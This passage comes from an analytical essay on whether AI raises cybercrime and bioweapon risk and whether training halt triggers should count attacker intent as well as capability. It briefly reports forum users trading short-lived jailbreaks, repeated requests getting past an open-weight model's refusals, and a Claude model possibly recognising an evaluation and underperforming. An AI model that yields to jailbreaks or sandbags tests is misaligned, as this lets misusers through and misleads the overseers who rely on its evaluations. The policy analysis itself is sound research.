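Anterola and colleagues cite total reported losses of $16.6 billion for 2024, so losses rose by about $4.3 billion. Even if criminals could have stolen none of the $893 million without AI, that money would account for only about a fifth of the increase. The true share could be higher, because victims often can't tell that a voice or message came from a machine, or lower, because some of those criminals would have cheated the same people anyway.

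Security companies report much larger shares. IBM (2026) found that one in four malicious data breaches was AI-enabled, up 56% in a year, and that these breaches cost $6 million on average, compared with $4.99 million for all breaches. CrowdStrike warned in February that AI-enabled attacks had nearly doubled in a year (Palmer, 2026, *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly, Warns CrowdStrike*). In a survey of victims of ransomware, software that locks files until the victim pays, two-thirds said that AI had made the attack more effective (Palmer, 2026, *Two-Thirds of Ransomware Victims Say AI Boosted Attack Effectiveness*). By October, CBS News had reported a still higher share in *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds*.

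These figures show that criminals use AI widely, but they are poor evidence of how much crime AI has added. A gang that polishes its emails with a chatbot may count as AI-enabled even if it would have sent them anyway in worse English, and victims can only guess what the attackers did. Companies that sell protection also have a reason to publicise the threat. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that incident reports are rarely enough to attribute a trend to AI with confidence.

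The estimate of global cybercrime damage that Anterola and colleagues use is too imprecise to show a modest effect from AI. It is about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, so AI could have added $20 billion without anyone being able to detect it in the total.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modeled nine types of attack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. For each type, they estimated the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the chance of success and the damage. The AI of the time raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine, and no one quantity accounted for most of the increase. The estimates came from experts and simulated experts, and Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. Still, they expect AI to change how many people attack as well as how well they do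 it, which no test of an AI model alone would capture.

### What happened to the beginners

The closest parallel to the novice with a biology chatbot is the novice hacker. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) studied novice hackers in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, using a Cambridge University archive of cybercrime forums. They collected nearly 98,000 AI-related discussion threads started between November 2022 and December 2025, and read about 3,200 of them closely. They then extended the collection to 10 July 2026.

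From the start, there was clear demand for "Dark AI", chatbots that sellers advertised as having no restrictions, and many forum members asked for free access. But Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that beginners used these tools to learn hacking or to produce working malware. People claiming to be the developers of one much-publicised product admitted it was just an unrestricted ChatGPT.

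Those who benefited from AI mostly knew how to program already. They used it for routine coding that they had once looked up online, and members repeatedly told beginners that they would be unable to recognise or fix the model's mistakes. From January 2026 many members began using Claude for coding, but beginners still complained that they could not get anything useful out of it. AI made more difference to work that was already repetitive, such as running fake social media accounts, filling websites with text and keeping up romance scams.

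Motive was plentiful and the models scored well on tests, yet unskilled people gained little, as the thresholds-too-low view predicts. This resembles the Active Site result, in which beginners with AI did no better at the central laboratory tasks than beginners without it.

The forums also contain evidence for the safeguards explanation. After late 2024, members complained that jailbreaks were hard to find and usually worked for only a few days or a week. Many then turned to open-weight models that they could run offline, although these were slower and less capable. Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards add enough friction to hinder crime on a large scale, even though a determined person can bypass them.

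The cybercrime forums show how people behave when they want to do harm and think AI might help. Long before anyone succeeds, they ask for tools, swap tricks, complain about refusals and move to other models. No similar activity has come to light among people who want mass deaths. Secrecy may explain part of that difference, but a shortage of such people is the more natural explanation. The forums therefore lend some support to both main views. The low number of attempts in biology looks like a result of scarce motive, while the beginners' failures in cybercrime suggest that attempts would often fail anyway.

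Hughes and colleagues could see only forums that anyone can join. Skilled groups work in private and have little reason to advertise a profitable method. The researchers argue, however, that a real breakthrough would have produced a trade in tools and guides, as earlier breakthroughs did, and they found no such trade.

### After a cyber threshold

*BioTIER* reports that OpenAI treats GPT-5.5, an April 2026 model, as High in both cybersecurity and biology. In cybersecurity, High means a model removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by running a whole operation against a reasonably well-defended target. The other companies provide no second example of a model rated this way. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold depends on additional expected harm at severe scale, so a model can meet OpenAI's standard without meeting Google's. Anterola and colleagues note that Anthropic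 dropped its cyber category in February 2026.

Both the 2025 fraud in the FBI's figures and the increase CrowdStrike reported came before GPT-5.5 existed. Hughes and colleagues saw no major disruption of hacking between April and July. The October ransomware report gives a high share, but the July survey asked a different question, so the two can't show a rise. Harm connected with AI therefore began before a model reached this threshold and did not clearly jump afterwards.

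Three months is a short time in which to look for a jump. OpenAI had also added protections to GPT-5.5, and Anthropic had restricted access to its Mythos model because of its cyber abilities. But the episode should make people cautious about what they infer from biology. If AI can cross a threshold without a visible jump in a field full of motivated criminals, scarce motive is not needed to explain the lack of a jump in biology.

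### Why hackers are an imperfect guide

A cyberattack needs no laboratory, materials or manual skill, so AI can help with nearly all of it. A criminal can also send 10,000 messages, profit from the five that work and use the results to improve the next batch. Someone making a biological weapon works on one long project with little feedback and no income. AI should therefore increase harm from cybercrime sooner than harm from biological weapons, and a modest rise in cybercrime suggests an even smaller rise in biological harm.

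Some differences work in the opposite direction. Beginners on the forums can already buy or copy ready-made scripts, so a chatbot adds little. Biology has no such market, so expert advice may help more there. Many forum members also lose interest in AI projects that make no money, but a lack of profit would not deter someone who wants mass deaths. Most online crime takes a little money from each of many victims, so total losses change gradually, whereas one successful biological attack could account for nearly all the harm from such attacks.

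Cyberattacks meant to kill, such as by disabling hospitals or water supplies, would be a closer comparison. They need no laboratory and bring no income unless the attacker demands a ransom. If AI made such attacks much easier and they still stayed rare, the most likely reason would be that few people want to carry them out.

### Open-weight models as a test

If filters at Anthropic and OpenAI are the main thing preventing attacks, attempts should rise once an open-weight model with abilities similar to those companies' models is available. The starting date for this test depends on how far open-weight models lag behind on biology.

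In August 2025, OpenAI retrained its open-weight model gpt-oss to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology, giving it web access and training it on tasks related to creating threats. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* reports that the retrained model still did worse than o3, which OpenAI rated below High. But James Zhang notes in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) that gpt-oss came within 1.2 percentage points of OpenAI's leading closed model on practical biology knowledge and troubleshooting. The Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 did about as well.

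By the summer of 2026, an open-weight model had probably passed that level. The non-profit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, and found it only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biology and cyber tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not complete the cyber test on it. Kimi K3 had also scored close to GPT-5.6 in Benchling's test.

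Britain's AI Security Institute has measured the lag between open-weight and frontier models most carefully, but only for cyber. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025, and warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities. The open-weight models' safeguards hardly slowed the testers. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but repeating the request a few times got past the refusal. Price was no obstacle either, since one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

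James Zhang cites a general estimate that open-weight models lag by six months to a year. OpenAI first treated a model as High capability in biology in July 2025, so by that estimate open-weight models reached a similar level between January and July 2026. GLM-5.2 fits that range. The test had therefore been running for five to eleven months by early December 2026.

Six months is too short for the absence of attacks to mean much. Even if open-weight models led to one successful attack a year on average, the chance of seeing none in six months would be 61%. The real chance would be higher because an attacker also needs time to prepare. A six-month project begun with GLM-5.2 in June would barely be finished by December.

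Signs of preparation should appear sooner than attacks. Forum hackers sought open-weight models soon after jailbreaks became unreliable. If closed models had been blocking many would-be mass murderers, some of them should have switched too, and a few should have boasted about it, asked for help or been careless enough to get arrested. No attacker or plotter in the known cases is on record as having turned to an open-weight model for biology. This is modest evidence against a large hidden demand, though it can't rule out a handful of careful people.

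The test also cannot separate scarce motive from weak models, because either would produce the same absence of attacks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* treats it as an open question whether such a model adds anything to what an attacker could already get from published genetic sequences and search tools. A laboratory trial that gave novices GLM-5.2 would help answer that question, and the result would apply directly to a model that nobody can withdraw.

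The spread of automated laboratories may test whether practical barriers prevent attacks. According to the same review, the barrier between digital advice and physical experiments should fall as these laboratories mature, and there are early signs that this has begun. If a lack of equipment and manual skill now stops attackers, attempts should start to succeed as the laboratories spread, unless their operators screen customers and orders. If few people are motivated to attack, the laboratories should make little difference.

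The open-weight test will also become harder to pass. If open-weight models lag by six months to a year, an equivalent of Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic judges could help even well-resourced attackers, would appear between December 2026 and June 2027. Several years without a rise in attempts after that would be much stronger evidence that motive is scarce than anything in the record so far.

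## Whether a halt trigger should count intent as well as capability

The evidence that could settle whether attackers are scarce may take years to arrive, but anyone drafting a halt trigger has to choose its wording before then. The trigger could stop training once a model can do something dangerous, or only once the model's abilities and the likely number of attackers together make the risk too high. With the numbers now available, the same model can meet one of these conditions and not the other.

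### What existing thresholds count

Developers already differ in how much they assume about the attacker when they set thresholds. Anterola and colleagues quote the wording that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic used in April 2026. That same month, James Zhang collected descriptions of attackers from twelve companies' policies. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) is a Chinese example.

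| Design | Example | Key wording | What it assumes about attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability alone | OpenAI, High level for cyberattacks | "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" | Nothing |
| Capability for a named kind of user | OpenAI, High level for biology | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to "'novice' actors" | Their training |
| Added expected harm | Google DeepMind, biology | "uplift in reference scenarios resulting in additional expected harm at severe scale" | Their resources and, in principle, their number |
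| Likelihood of harm | Anthropic, biology | "no significant increase in likelihood" of individuals or small teams causing catastrophe | In principle, their number |
| Threat scenarios | Meta | "competent, incentivized adversaries" | Their skill and resources, with motive taken for granted |
| Threat sources | Shanghai AI Lab | deployment environment, threat source and enabling capability | Where the threat comes from |

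Only some of OpenAI's thresholds are based on capability alone, although people often cite the company as the example of a capability-only approach. The High level for biology refers to a novice, and one of the two conditions for the Critical level refers to an expert. The Critical level is the closest OpenAI has to a halt trigger, because the company's framework requires safeguards at that level during development as well as before release.

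Google DeepMind's wording allows more consideration of intent, since expected harm depends on how many people try. But a "reference scenario" may begin with an attacker who has already decided to act, in which case the number of such people is again left out. In November 2025 Google DeepMind judged that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached its biology threshold, months after OpenAI and Anthropic had begun treating their own models as having crossed theirs. The models, tests and wording all differed, so nobody can say how much the wording contributed to the different judgments.

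Anthropic's policy has moved in the same direction with version 3.2. It now calls for a compelling argument that catastrophic harm has not become significantly more likely, instead of listing in advance the tests that would show a model has crossed a biology threshold. A company could meet that standard by showing that its model is weak, or by arguing that hardly anyone would misuse a strong one.

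In its first framework, published in February 2025, Meta started from threat scenarios and promised to stop development if a model would uniquely enable one of them and no safeguard was good enough. The April 2026 version describes attackers ranging from small cells of low or moderate skill to groups with extensive resources. All of them are "incentivized", so they vary in capability but not in intent.

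Shanghai AI Lab assessed models using a framework it wrote with Concordia AI, a safety organisation based in Beijing. The framework has an explicit halt trigger, which requires suspending the development or deployment of any model in the "red zone", and its analysis includes the source of the threat. The laboratory tested 18 models available by July 2025 and put none in the red zone. For biology and chemistry, it could not rule out that most belonged in the yellow zone, which calls for stronger safeguards. However, the tests measured hazardous knowledge, skill at fixing laboratory protocols and willingness to refuse, and the laboratory acknowledged that it would need detailed threat modelling to say more.

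None of these designs requires anyone to estimate how many people want to commit mass murder. Three of the twelve companies in Zhang's survey (Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia) don't describe an attacker.

### International proposals

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk. The commitments, quoted in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), let companies define a threshold by model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, deployment contexts or other risk factors. A company can therefore keep its promise whether or not its threshold counts intent.

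Chinese and Western scientists who met in Beijing in March 2024 proposed, as an international red line, that no AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the United Nations in September 2025, lists help with such weapons among the things governments might prohibit. Neither condition depends on how many people would want the help. Two other well-known appeals, the March 2023 open letter for a six-month pause and the October 2025 statement against building superintelligence, have no weapons condition and are based on how powerful AI is in general.

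The published red lines that cover weapons are all based on capability. A trigger that also counted intent would be new and would need a number that no government has published.

### A halt at 1% a year

Suppose governments agreed to halt training when the yearly chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic, as calculated with GovAI's model, reached 1%. On the central estimates, AI coaching raises that chance from 0.15% to 1.05%. In the table, the AI's abilities stay fixed and only the attempt rate changes, by a factor of ten in each direction.

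| Attempt rate | Yearly risk without AI | Yearly risk with AI | Halt if total risk reaches 1%? | Halt if AI adds 1 percentage point? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the central estimate | 0.015% | 0.11% | No | No |
| Central estimate | 0.15% | 1.05% | Yes | No |
| Ten times the central estimate | 1.5% | 10% | Yes, but the risk was over 1% without AI | Yes |

Changing the attempt rate alone can determine whether the same model passes or fails. For people with biology doctorates and for science graduates, the whole tenfold range lies within GovAI's own 90% interval, so neither result requires an extreme assumption. In the middle row, cutting the attempt rate by 5% would bring the risk down to the threshold. The experts and forecasters who reviewed the report put the risk with AI at 0.6%, which would let training continue.

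The last column matters because a halt can remove only the risk that AI adds. At the highest attempt rate, a trigger based on total risk would stop the training of even a model that knew no biology. Koessler and colleagues therefore prefer to measure the increase in risk where AI worsens an existing danger, and to state it in absolute terms. They point out that a 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths. This change is sensible, but it reverses the result in the middle row, where AI adds only 0.9 points.

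A more worrying problem is that a low attempt rate can keep the estimated risk below the trigger despite a large rise in capability. Suppose AI let every science graduate and biologist in the model do the laboratory work, instead of 11% of the graduates and 40% of the biologists. More than five million people could then get past both the laboratory and the practical barriers. At a tenth of the central attempt rate, the yearly risk would be only about 0.7%, so a 1% trigger would allow training to continue. If the estimate of intent later proved too low, those people would already have the ability.

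The dispute over intent matters less if the risk limit is much stricter. According to a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, British regulators consider a yearly chance above 1 in 10,000 of an accident killing 1,000 people unacceptable in the transport of dangerous substances. Even at the lowest attempt rate in the table, AI adds about nine times that much risk, and each modeled epidemic kills at least 10,000 people, so the AI model would fail the British limit in every row. The comparison is rough, because the limit covers one industry in one country and AI may bring much larger benefits. But it shows that the attempt rate changes the outcome only when the limit falls within the range of plausible risk estimates.

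Governments also have to specify which dangers a limit covers. American regulators once set a limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers from a rocket launch, and later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million. The 1% limit in the example covers only lone attackers with engineered viruses. If governments meant to accept 1% for all kinds of AI-enabled mass killing combined, they would have to set a lower limit for this kind.

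### The case for capability alone

An outsider can test a model's abilities before anyone misuses them. In April 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 had completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in two of ten attempts, and it applied the safeguards that its policy required. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the same exercise in six of ten attempts when Britain's AI Security Institute tested it. Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold, so the stronger result triggered no required safeguards. Anterola and colleagues propose a common rule under which any full completion within a fixed computing budget would meet the threshold. Both models would have met it, and applying the rule would not have required an estimate of how many criminals were interested in such attacks.

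Biology has no equally good test. In Anthropic's trials, people using Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as well as those without it, and people using Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as well. Anthropic had chosen a ratio of 2 as its signal of concern, but the samples were small and the figures were published without margins of error, so the gap between 1.97 and 2 means very little. Testers then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. It may have been weaker, the difference may have been chance, or the model may have recognised the test and underperformed. People would therefore argue about measurement under a capability trigger too. But developers can repeat a trial with more people, whereas a larger sample of AI users would reveal little about the handful who might attempt mass murder.

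Intent can also change faster than a government could impose a halt. The vehicle attacks of 2016 and 2017 spread within about a year, with no change in technology. A government might allow a model to be trained because few people seem interested in biological weapons. If one famous attack then drew imitators, the model would already exist.

Developers could still withdraw a hosted model at that point, but a decision to release open weights has to remain sound for as long as anyone keeps a copy. A risk of 1% a year adds up to almost 10% over ten years, even if intent never rises. For the same reason, Zhang argues that developers of open-weight models have the greatest need to think about attackers before release. He also finds that major ones such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have said the least publicly about attackers.

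Koessler and colleagues warn that tying important decisions to risk estimates gives companies a reason to produce low estimates, and that the uncertainty lends those estimates "an added veneer of plausibility". The attempt rate is the easiest figure in the calculation to understate, because hardly anyone outside government can check it. Companies know what their models can do and how people use them, but governments hold the intelligence about how many attackers there are, what they can do and what they want.

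This problem would be worse between rival states. An estimate of intent rests partly on informants, intercepted messages and abandoned plots, which no government would show to a competitor. In the example above, a government that wanted to keep training would only need to report an attempt rate 5% below the central estimate. Inspectors could rerun a disputed capability test, but would have no similar way to check another country's judgement about its own extremists.

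Capability inspections would not be easy either, since states and companies guard their best models. But they might allow supervised tests in which inspectors see the results without receiving the model. I can't think of a similar way to check a secret estimate of how many people want to kill.

### The case for counting intent

Koessler and colleagues call capability an imperfect proxy for risk, because risk also depends on how many people might misuse a model and on their means and willingness to do so. They found that companies setting capability thresholds mostly asked whether a model could lead to large-scale harm and paid less attention to how likely that harm was. They argue that leaving out likelihood can make thresholds too strict.

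In April 2026, Anthropic wrote that, on a literal reading of its upper biology threshold, Claude Opus 4.7 and "many models already" gave significant help to the attackers described in the threshold. Anthropic thought this reading missed the risks the policy was meant to address, and said it would probably revise the text. A company can revise its own policy, but if the same wording had been the halt trigger in a treaty, a literal reading would have stopped training at several companies over models that Anthropic did not think posed those risks.

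A trigger that fires whenever developers cannot rule out danger has a similar weakness. When it released Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic warned that clearly ruling out the next threshold might soon be "difficult or impossible" with existing methods. As models improve, the trigger would eventually fire for all of them and stay on until someone invented a better test.

Weighing a halt against its costs requires some view of intent. GovAI values the extra deaths in its AI scenario at about $100 billion a year. That figure would be about $10 billion if the attempt rate were a tenth as high, and about $1 trillion if it were ten times as high. If this were the only danger that a halt reduced, delaying new medicines and other benefits worth $200 billion a year would be worthwhile only at the highest of these attempt rates. Whoever sets a capability-only trigger makes a judgement about intent implicitly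 when choosing the capability level.

GovAI recommends targeted safeguards, such as filters and controlled access, which fall well short of a halt. It compares them to making seatbelts compulsory instead of banning cars. This advice suits hosted models better than open-weight models.

Needless halts could also make later ones harder to enforce. In a 2009 study of American tornadoes, the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with a higher rate of false warnings. The parallel is loose because residents soon learn whether a tornado has come, whereas governments could not tell from the absence of an attack whether a halt had prevented one or had been unnecessary. Companies that had lost money would have a strong incentive to argue that it had been unnecessary.

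Counting intent could make a trigger stricter as well as more lenient. If police began to uncover several serious biological plots a year, a trigger that included intent would fire at a lower level of capability, while the threshold for a capability-only trigger would stay the same.

### Singer's formula and the Biological Weapons Convention

Governments have long combined capability and intent when they judge one another. In the 1958 article *Threat-Perception and the Armament-Tension Dilemma*, the political scientist J. David Singer described perceived threat as estimated capability multiplied by estimated intent. If either is zero, so is the perceived threat, which explains why Britain's nuclear weapons don't frighten the United States.

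Singer also saw a problem with the formula. Governments find it hard to observe a rival's intent, so they tend to infer it from the rival's weapons, which means that in practice they don't estimate intent and capability separately. Each side then takes the other's preparations as proof of hostility.

Singer was writing about states that have both the weapons and the intentions. With AI, a company supplies the capability and strangers supply the intent, so studying the model can't show how many of those strangers are dangerous. A government can watch a rival's leaders for signs that their intentions are changing, but it doesn't know whom to watch to prevent an attack by an unknown loner.

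The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, bases its ban on purpose. It prohibits biological agents and toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification, along with equipment designed to use them for hostile purposes. A laboratory may grow a dangerous organism to develop a vaccine but not to make a weapon. Because the ban doesn't depend on a list of organisms or methods, it also covers those discovered after 1975. A list of forbidden AI abilities would become outdated much faster than a rule based on purpose.

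A halt trigger that relied on each state's account of intent would have the same weakness as the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspection system. The Soviet Union co-sponsored the convention, then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, which Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged in 1992. Negotiators spent years on a protocol for inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put commercial and defence secrets at risk.

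Inspections might not have solved this problem, since the same equipment can be used for a vaccine programme or a weapon. But the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, shows that a rule about purpose can work alongside measurable limits. It too bans chemicals according to their purpose, but it also lists particular chemicals and sets quantities above which states must declare their production and accept inspections. The negotiators judged which chemicals people were likely to misuse and turned that judgement into quantities an inspector can check.

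### A fixed assumption about intent

AI regulators could do something similar by agreeing on an attempt rate in advance and using it to set the capability level at which training must stop. This is close to what Koessler and colleagues recommend. They would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then use that limit to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on those thresholds for decisions, including whether to pause. They would not base these decisions on risk estimates alone until the estimates become more reliable.

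GovAI's figures show how the conversion might work. Suppose governments want a halt when AI adds one percentage point to the yearly chance of an epidemic. The table shows how much AI would have to raise science graduates' success rate in the laboratory to reach that limit. It leaves out the other two groups and any effect of AI on whether people want to attack.

| Assumed attempts per million science graduates a year | Rise in laboratory success that would trigger a halt |
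|---|---|
| 0.003 (bottom of GovAI's range) | None; even universal success would not be enough |
| 0.03 (central estimate) | 32 percentage points |
| 0.1 | 10 percentage points |
| 0.3 (top of GovAI's range) | 3 percentage points |

Once governments have chosen a row, the trigger no longer refers to intent. An inspector would need only the result of a laboratory trial to apply it. Everyone could also see the assumption behind the number, which they couldn't if the trigger used words such as "significant" or "meaningful".

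The most cautious assumption in the table would set a limit that is hard to test. Training would stop if a model helped 3 in every 100 graduates. If 1% of graduates succeed without AI, a trial would need roughly 800 people to have the usual 80% chance of detecting that effect, about five times as many as took part at Active Site. A ten-point rise would need only about 170, so an assumption of 0.1, about three times the central estimate, would be cautious and still set a limit that a trial of realistic size could check. The historical record also gives some support for an assumption below 0.3. Applying ten times GovAI's central rates to everyone in its three groups would imply about 26 serious attempts a year, nearly all of them unknown to the public.

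Anterola and colleagues, who left the biological version of their formula without numbers, would probably object that these figures look more reliable than they are. They argue that estimates for biological attacks, unlike those for cybercrime, can't be corrected using records of attacks and losses, because the attacks being modeled have never happened. The numbers in a biological model therefore remain structured guesses by experts.

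They instead offer a specification for a future floor, a minimum standard for all companies. It would apply when simulations based on expert estimates show that AI raises an attacker's chance of success by more than an agreed multiple, such as two, at the 90th percentile. Read literally, this means that at least a tenth of the simulations exceed the multiple. The improvement would have to come at the stages where attackers now get stuck, because better answers to questions that models already handle well would change little. The estimates for those stages don't exist yet.

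A multiple of this kind can be calculated without knowing how often people attempt attacks, but it doesn't show whether a danger that grew sevenfold was serious or negligible to begin with. It would suit a rule that requires better safeguards, but a halt is disruptive enough to need some estimate of the absolute risk, even a poor one.

Zhang's proposal deals with a different part of the assumption. He wants developers to describe the attacker before they run a test, much as medical researchers register a plan before a trial. His profile covers skill with AI, knowledge of the subject, organisation, equipment, money and time. An independent body would check that each test matched the profile, and a public register would record both. This would stop a company from deciding after a bad result that it had assumed too capable an attacker.

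Intent is not among the six entries in Zhang's profile. One of Zhang's examples is a radicalised graduate researcher who has pursued an attack for months, but the profile includes only the months. To count intent, a halt trigger would need another entry for how many such people governments assume there are. Some of the other entries have better evidence. For example, nearly all of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000.

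Governments would have to choose the assumed number of attackers, since they hold the relevant intelligence and companies have an interest in a low figure. In an international agreement, governments could negotiate one public figure without revealing the intelligence behind their own estimates. That figure would be partly political, like most safety limits, but it would be harder to manipulate than a new estimate for every model because governments would set it before they knew whose model it would stop.

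A fixed figure will go out of date, so the agreement would need regular reviews, perhaps once a year. Reviewers could look at arrests, failed plots, confirmed attempts to misuse models and any sign that easier methods were attracting new people. They should be able to tighten the limit quickly after a surge in plots, but should wait longer before loosening it, because a few quiet years are weak evidence that intent has fallen. For open weights, the figure would have to cover the worst period likely during the many years people could use the model, not just the year before release.

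Regulators could also use two risk limits, as the British nuclear industry does. Above the higher limit, a risk is unacceptable whatever the cost of reducing it. Between the two, operators must reduce the risk until the cost of further measures would be grossly disproportionate to their benefit. For AI, crossing the lower limit could trigger safeguards based on capability alone, because a false alarm there would do only modest damage. A halt could apply above the higher limit, where the risk would be calculated from both capability and the agreed figure for intent.

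The weakness of this compromise is that governments will disagree about what counts as "cautious". Those that want to keep training will call 0.03 cautious, which gives a limit of 32 points, while those that fear AI will ask for 0.3, which gives a limit of 3. Every review would reopen that argument. The agreement should therefore keep the old figure in force until the parties agree on a new one. Otherwise, a single government could end a halt by refusing to attend the review.
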